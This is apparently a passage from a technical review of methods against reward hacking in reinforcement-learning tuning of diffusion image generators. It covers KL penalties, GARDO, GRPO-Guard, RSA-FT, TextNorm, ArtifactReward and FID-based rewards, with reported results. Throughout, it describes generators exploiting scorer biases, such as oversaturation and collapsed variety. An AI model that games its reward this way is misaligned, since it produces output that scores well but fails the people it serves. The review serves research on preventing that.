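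Lowering the penalty weight β from 0.5 to 0.2 doubles the reward and makes the drift almost five times as large. Both changes are the same whether or not people like glossy pictures. But a β of 1 gives up most of the possible improvement if people do like them, and a β of 0.2 ruins the model if they don't. The best weight therefore depends on how far the scorer can be trusted, which the penalty doesn't measure.

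The probability that a diffusion model makes a particular finished picture has no simple formula, so practical methods compare the two models step by step. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) penalize the squared difference between the two models' predictions at each denoising step. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without this penalty.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Reward reached | DeQA | ImageReward |
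|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the penalty, the model reached almost the same rewards and lost little or no quality according to the held-out metrics. In the PickScore runs, those metrics rose even without the penalty, so they did not show that the unpenalised model was producing pictures in a single style, nearly identical even when the random starting noise differed. The penalty prevented this in the published examples.

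The main drawback is that the penalised model needed longer training to reach the same reward. Liu and colleagues also report that some prompts still led to reward hacking. They relied on automatic metrics and examples, so we don't know how people would have rated the difference.

He and colleagues measured how much the penalty limits improvement when the amount of training is fixed. They trained the same generator to draw the right number of objects, from one to nine. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy had risen from 28% to 77% without a penalty, but only to 56% with a β of 0.01 and 41% with a β of 0.04. A lighter penalty may limit improvement less. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a β of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking in a run with four rewards, without lowering the final value of any of them.

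The closest older counterpart to Liu and colleagues' KL penalty is the PIRM contest's ceiling on RMSE, though they took the penalty from reinforcement learning. PIRM measured the distance to the true original image, whereas a KL penalty measures the distance to the original generator. The penalty therefore also limits improvement where that generator was bad, as in the counting experiment. Both methods limit only an average, so PIRM's entries could still distort small areas badly, and a penalty averaged over prompts may allow large changes on a few of them. This could explain why Liu and colleagues still saw reward hacking on some prompts, though they did not test this explanation.

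### Penalising only suspicious pictures

He and colleagues argue that a model needs the penalty only for pictures whose reward is misleading. Their method, GARDO (December 2025), looks for such pictures by comparing the training reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For each scorer it computes a win rate w, the share of the other pictures in the batch that a picture beats. The suspicion score is

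U = w(training reward) − average of w(other scorers)

If a picture beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on ImageReward and 30% on the aesthetic predictor, U is 0.90 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.65. A picture that beats about 90% of the batch on all three has a U near zero. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the tenth of pictures with the highest U.

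The method also makes the current model the new reference after 100 training steps, or sooner if the drift passes a threshold. This prevents the penalty from growing so large that it stops all progress.

To preserve variety, GARDO uses the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, to compare the pictures made for the same prompt. It multiplies the training signal of each better-than-average picture by that picture's distance from its nearest neighbour. If two such pictures score equally well but have distances of 0.3 and 0.05, the first gets six times the signal of the second. GARDO doesn't scale the signal of below-average pictures this way, so it doesn't reward the model for making strange, bad ones.

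The table compares runs of 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. The run with a penalty on every picture also skipped the usual division by the standard deviation, but skipping it alone made little difference.

| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
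| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as fast as the unpenalised run and avoided most of the damage, though HPSv3 still ended below its starting value. The GARDO paper also reports good results on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but GARDO uses those two scorers to choose which pictures to penalise, so they are not independent checks. The diversity figure isn't independent either, because it uses the same DINOv3 features as the diversity bonus. With a different reinforcement-learning method, DiffusionNFT, GARDO raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity fell to 14.6. No people rated the pictures.

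GARDO keeps updating its reference, so nothing in it limits the total drift from the original model. Its safety depends on the other two scorers detecting problems, and they can't detect a fault they share with the training reward.

Maximum differentiation also involves finding pictures on which scorers disagree, but people then decide which scorer is right. GARDO skips that step and treats every large disagreement as a reason for caution. It cites research on uncertainty in reinforcement learning as its inspiration, but none of the work on image metrics.

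### Limiting each update

Flow-GRPO already has a safeguard called clipping, which should keep a few high-scoring pictures from changing the model too much. For each denoising step, training computes the ratio of the new model's probability of taking that step to the old model's. Once the ratio leaves a narrow range around 1, the step stops contributing to the update.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the safeguard fails on one side. Write Δ for the difference between the old and new models' predictions, s for the strength of the noise that the sampler adds at that step, and z for the random noise itself. Then

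log(ratio) = −‖Δ‖² / (2s²) − (Δ · z) / s

The second term averages to zero, but the first is always negative, so the ratio tends to fall below 1. In one Flow-GRPO run, no step reached the upper limit, so training could keep reinforcing the steps behind high-scoring pictures without restraint.

GRPO-Guard removes the first term and rescales the second so that the same limits suit every step. It also evens out update sizes, which had differed by a factor of about 20 between denoising steps. Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty in these experiments. They averaged three held-out scores (HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), scaled so that the untuned model scores 1.

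| Generator and training reward | Average without GRPO-Guard | Average with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text accuracy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The rewards barely changed, so most of the damage was avoidable at that level of reward. People who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred GRPO-Guard, especially for image quality. But the baseline had no penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO-Guard works better than a KL penalty.

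In the PickScore run, too, the average of the scores was a poor measure of image quality. It was already well above 1 without GRPO-Guard, even though the model drew nearly the same face every time and distorted people's bodies.

Better clipping makes training steadier but doesn't change which pictures the reward model scores highest. Wang and colleagues accept that it can't eliminate hacking caused by the reward model's limitations. Clipping has no close precedent among the older metrics. SVT-AV1's sharpening filter limits how much each pixel of the finished picture can change, not how much a model can change in one training update.

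### Smoothing the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) proposes RSA-FT, which replaces a picture's reward with the lowest reward among very similar pictures. Suppose picture A scores 0.9, but a tiny change can lower its score to 0.4. Picture B scores 0.8 and never falls below 0.75 under changes of the same size. RSA-FT gives B the higher reward, although ordinary training would give it to A.

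Searching all the nearby pictures would take too long, so the method takes one step in the direction in which the reward r falls fastest:

x′ = x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖

The researchers set ρ to 0.01. They shift the generator's weights in the same way, compute the training gradient with both shifts in place, and apply it to the original weights. Each update must therefore work for slightly different pictures and slightly different versions of the generator.

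To support the idea, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and measured how sharp the reward was around the generated images. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. But the measurements come from successive points in training, and anything that rises steadily during a run will correlate negatively with anything that falls steadily.

The tuning experiments are better evidence. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after training on HPS with AlignProp and ReFL, two methods that follow the reward's gradient.

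| Training method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

AlignProp alone lowered PickScore, and adding RSA-FT reversed the drop. RSA-FT also greatly increased HPS, the reward being optimized, so it seems to have made training more effective as well as safer. The gains were small with ReFL and smaller still on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.

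Seventeen people compared pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and preferred the RSA-FT versions for their look 57% to 65% of the time and for their match to the prompt 57% to 68% of the time. The researchers call this supporting evidence because the study was too small to be conclusive. Each training step probably takes substantial extra compute, since the method needs one gradient to find the shift in the weights and another to make the update.

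RSA-FT closely resembles E-LPIPS, except that E-LPIPS averages over random transformations, while RSA-FT uses the worst small change it can find. The RSA-FT paper cites smoothing methods for classifiers but not E-LPIPS. The smoothing in both methods probably won't remove a scorer's general biases, such as one towards strong colours, because slightly different pictures with strong colours will score well too.

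The alternative is to train the reward model itself adversarially, as researchers have done with LPIPS and CLIP. The RSA-FT paper calls this impractical for human preferences because it would need a larger model and more labelled data. Croce and colleagues' retrained CLIP is more encouraging, though they did not test it as a reward.

### Combining and calibrating scorers

Using a weighted sum of several rewards is the simplest way to reduce what a model gains by exploiting a fault in one of them. Super-resolution contests and learned codecs have combined metrics in the same way. It works only partly in text-to-image tuning. Hong and colleagues still saw oversaturated pictures after combining HPS with Grounding DINO. In another study, He and colleagues weighted text accuracy at 80% and two other scorers at 10% each, and the model took much longer to learn to write text.

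Kim and colleagues proposed a different correction, TextNorm, in which a picture has to match its own prompt better than it matches similar but wrong prompts. If x₀ is the prompt, x₁ to xₘ are the wrong prompts, y is the picture and r is the original scorer, the new score is

exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(r(xᵢ, y)/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how much small differences between scores affect the result. If a picture scores 0.80 for "two dogs", 0.79 for "three dogs" and 0.30 for "three cats", its TextNorm score for "two dogs" at a τ of 0.1 is only 0.52, because "three dogs" scores almost as high. If "three dogs" had scored 0.50, the result would have been 0.95.

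The wrong prompts come from a language model guided by examples of typical mistakes. Suitable wrong prompts raised PickScore's chance of scoring a matching picture above a non-matching one from 76% to 78%, but random prompts lowered it to 64%.

Kim and colleagues then combined the TextNorm versions of PickScore and ImageReward. For some prompts they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ · variance

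If the two scorers give a picture 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, so subtracting the variance with a λ of 1 leaves 0.51. A picture that gets 0.6 from both keeps that score. This combination raised the accuracy to 82%. Both scorers have to score each picture against every prompt in the set, so with the correct prompt and ten wrong ones, each picture needs 22 scores instead of one.

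In the human evaluation, models tuned with TextNorm on a fixed set of high-scoring pictures won about twice as many comparisons on matching the prompt, without losing image quality.

Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell under reinforcement learning because their labellers focused on the prompt, but TextNorm's formula may be another cause. If a glossy look adds 0.1 to a picture's score for every prompt, the 0.1 cancels out. TextNorm therefore removes any bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt, which should protect against some of the style biases in preference scorers. But it also removes credit for sharpness or good lighting, so the generator is rewarded less for preserving them.

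Chen and colleagues also correct the scorer's bias, but to prevent loss of variety. Their method learns a correction for the general bias towards glossy pictures that they had found in HPS. It learns this correction in the space where HPS compares pictures with prompts, then trains the generator on the corrected score. The correction covers only the bias it was trained on, so a generator may still exploit other biases.

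Kim and colleagues cite work on ensembles of reward models for text, but not the older practice of combining image metrics.

### Patching a blind spot

Hong and colleagues designed ArtifactReward to detect the distorted objects that other rewards overlook. To score a picture, they put a yes-or-no question about artefacts to the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they did not retrain. They used about 200 generated pictures, some with artefacts and some without, to improve the question's wording.

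The process starts with a plain question and finds the pictures where that question produces the wrong answer. A language model then suggests what went wrong and rewrites the question. The best versions go into the next round. One of the final questions lists specific faults, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures, ArtifactReward scored the clean one higher in 161 and tied on two. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing scorer. Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards during training.

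| Training reward and model size | Realism without patch | Realism with patch | Aesthetics without patch | Aesthetics with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS, small | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| HPS, large | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, small | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Grounding DINO, large | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Alignment judge, small | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

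Realism improved in every case. Training on HPS alone had made the large model less realistic than the untuned model, which scored 0.55, but with the patch it became more realistic than the untuned model. The patch lowered the aesthetic score of the HPS models, which Hong and colleagues attribute to a weaker emphasis on exaggerated colour. If they are right, the models probably hadn't deserved some of the points they lost.

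GPT-4o gave all of these ratings. Two fine-tuned language models scored a second benchmark, and their scores mostly indicated that the patch helped there too. People labelled the pictures used to test the scorer, but they did not rate the output of the tuned generators. Language models therefore evaluated generators that had been tuned on a reward from another language model. If all of these models fail to detect the same distortions, part of the measured gain is not real.

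Hong and colleagues did not test whether a generator can game the patch, but there are reasons to think it could. ArtifactReward still ranked the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and training would push the generator towards pictures like those. Sabour and colleagues had also fooled its underlying model by writing "4:45" on a clock. And because the question makes an exception for deliberate artistic effects, a generator might avoid a penalty for a misshapen hand by turning the whole picture into a painting.

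Metric researchers have also long patched known faults, although Hong and colleagues cite none of the earlier examples. Apple added training terms for text and colour to its codec, and VMAF got a patched version, NEG, which failed when researchers trained decoders on it directly. Researchers could easily run the same test on ArtifactReward by training a generator on it alone for a long time and showing people the results.

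### Retraining the scorer during tuning

None of the methods described so far updates its scorer as the generator changes. A scorer could learn from the generator's latest pictures, just as CLIC tests metrics on the latest codecs. After each round of tuning, people would compare new pictures with old ones, and the scorer would train on their choices. This would close the gap between the pictures the scorer has learned from and those it has to judge, but it would need new human comparisons every round. ArtifactReward suggests, though, that a few hundred labelled pictures may be enough to correct one specific fault.

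Adversarial training, as used in super-resolution and in Apple's codec, does this without human labels, because its second network keeps learning as the generator improves. But that network rewards only realism, so training needs other loss terms too. In text-to-image work, someone would also have to choose the real pictures the network learns from. If they were all photographs, the reward would penalize an oil painting even when the prompt asked for one.

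### Rewarding a whole set of pictures

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, presented at the ICML conference, counter the loss of variety by using FID as the reward. FID compares the features of generated and real pictures by their means and their spread. For a single feature, it reduces to

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the generated pictures, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for the real ones. Suppose the feature is colour saturation, and real pictures have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A model whose pictures all have a saturation of exactly 0.5 gets a distance of 0.04 because it lacks variety. A model with the right spread but a mean of 0.7 gets the same distance because its pictures are too colourful.

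FID normally needs about 50,000 pictures to be reliable, and it gives one score for the whole set, which doesn't show which pictures helped. Li and colleagues therefore keep a set of 5,000 generated pictures, replace 50 of them with new ones, and use the negative of the altered set's FID as the reward for those 50. They repeat this with other groups of 50, train on the best quarter of the results, and regenerate the whole set with the current model every ten steps.

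They tested this on SiT, a generator that draws pictures of named ImageNet categories.

| Model | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SiT before tuning | 8.30 |
| Tuned on ImageReward | 34.26 |
| Tuned on FID | 5.77 |

Tuning on ImageReward produced similar-looking pictures with strange rainbow patterns. As expected, the model trained on FID had the best FID, but the same distance computed with a different feature network also fell, from 230 to 165, so the model probably didn't just exploit one network's blind spots. The best run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. Again, no people rated the results.

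Part of the gain also depends on how the model generates its images. Reinforcement learning needs a sampler that adds random noise at each step, while users normally run a faster one without it. With the faster sampler, further training hardly improved the FID. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting only the eight weights used to average eight saved versions of another generator. The FID improved only from 3.74 to 3.52. There was also little room to game the FID with so few weights, as in the search for holographic display weights.

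This correction carried over from image evaluation, and Li and colleagues cite the paper that introduced FID. The correction comes close to Blau and Michaeli's definition of perceptual quality. But FID needs a suitable collection of real pictures. ImageNet has one for each category, whereas nobody has thousands of real pictures for "a dolphin riding a bike".

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, avoid this difficulty by comparing the tuned model with the original generator, which can make pictures for any prompt. They point out that the usual KL penalty acts on the steps of the generation process. It can therefore charge a model for changing those steps even if the finished pictures stay the same. Their method, DFR, keeps a penalty of that kind and adds a term for the finished pictures:

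new reward = reward + λ · set term

One version rewards diversity directly. Its set term is the negative of a picture's average similarity to the others made for the same prompt. Suppose three of four pictures are near copies with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.4 to each of them. The average similarity is 0.73 for each copy and 0.40 for the fourth picture. With a λ of 0.3, the set term gives the fourth picture a 0.1 advantage, so its score before that term can be up to 0.1 lower than a copy's without its total being lower.

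On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DFR matched the rewards of training with only the usual penalty and produced up to 29% more diversity. In one comparison, it reached a text accuracy of 0.96 with 17% more diversity and 1% more training time. Unlike GARDO, DFR adds its bonus to bad pictures as well as good ones, so if λ is too high, DFR could reward pictures just for being odd.

### Has anyone capped a reward?

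No published text-to-image reward seems to cap the credit for colour, sharpness or gloss the way VMAF NEG caps it for contrast. GenEval scores and the win rates in Pref-GRPO can't exceed 1, but that limit applies to the total score, so a generator can still use saturation to reach it.

The FID reward is the nearest equivalent, because it rewards saturation only until the pictures are as colourful as the real ones and penalises it beyond that point. But it scores the set as a whole, so one garish picture can go unpenalised among many dull ones.

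A closer copy of NEG could use pictures from the untuned generator as its reference. That generator would make a few for each prompt, and the scorer would give no credit for saturation or contrast above their level. Like NEG, this would deny credit for improvements that people want, such as brighter colours when the untuned generator's pictures were too dull.
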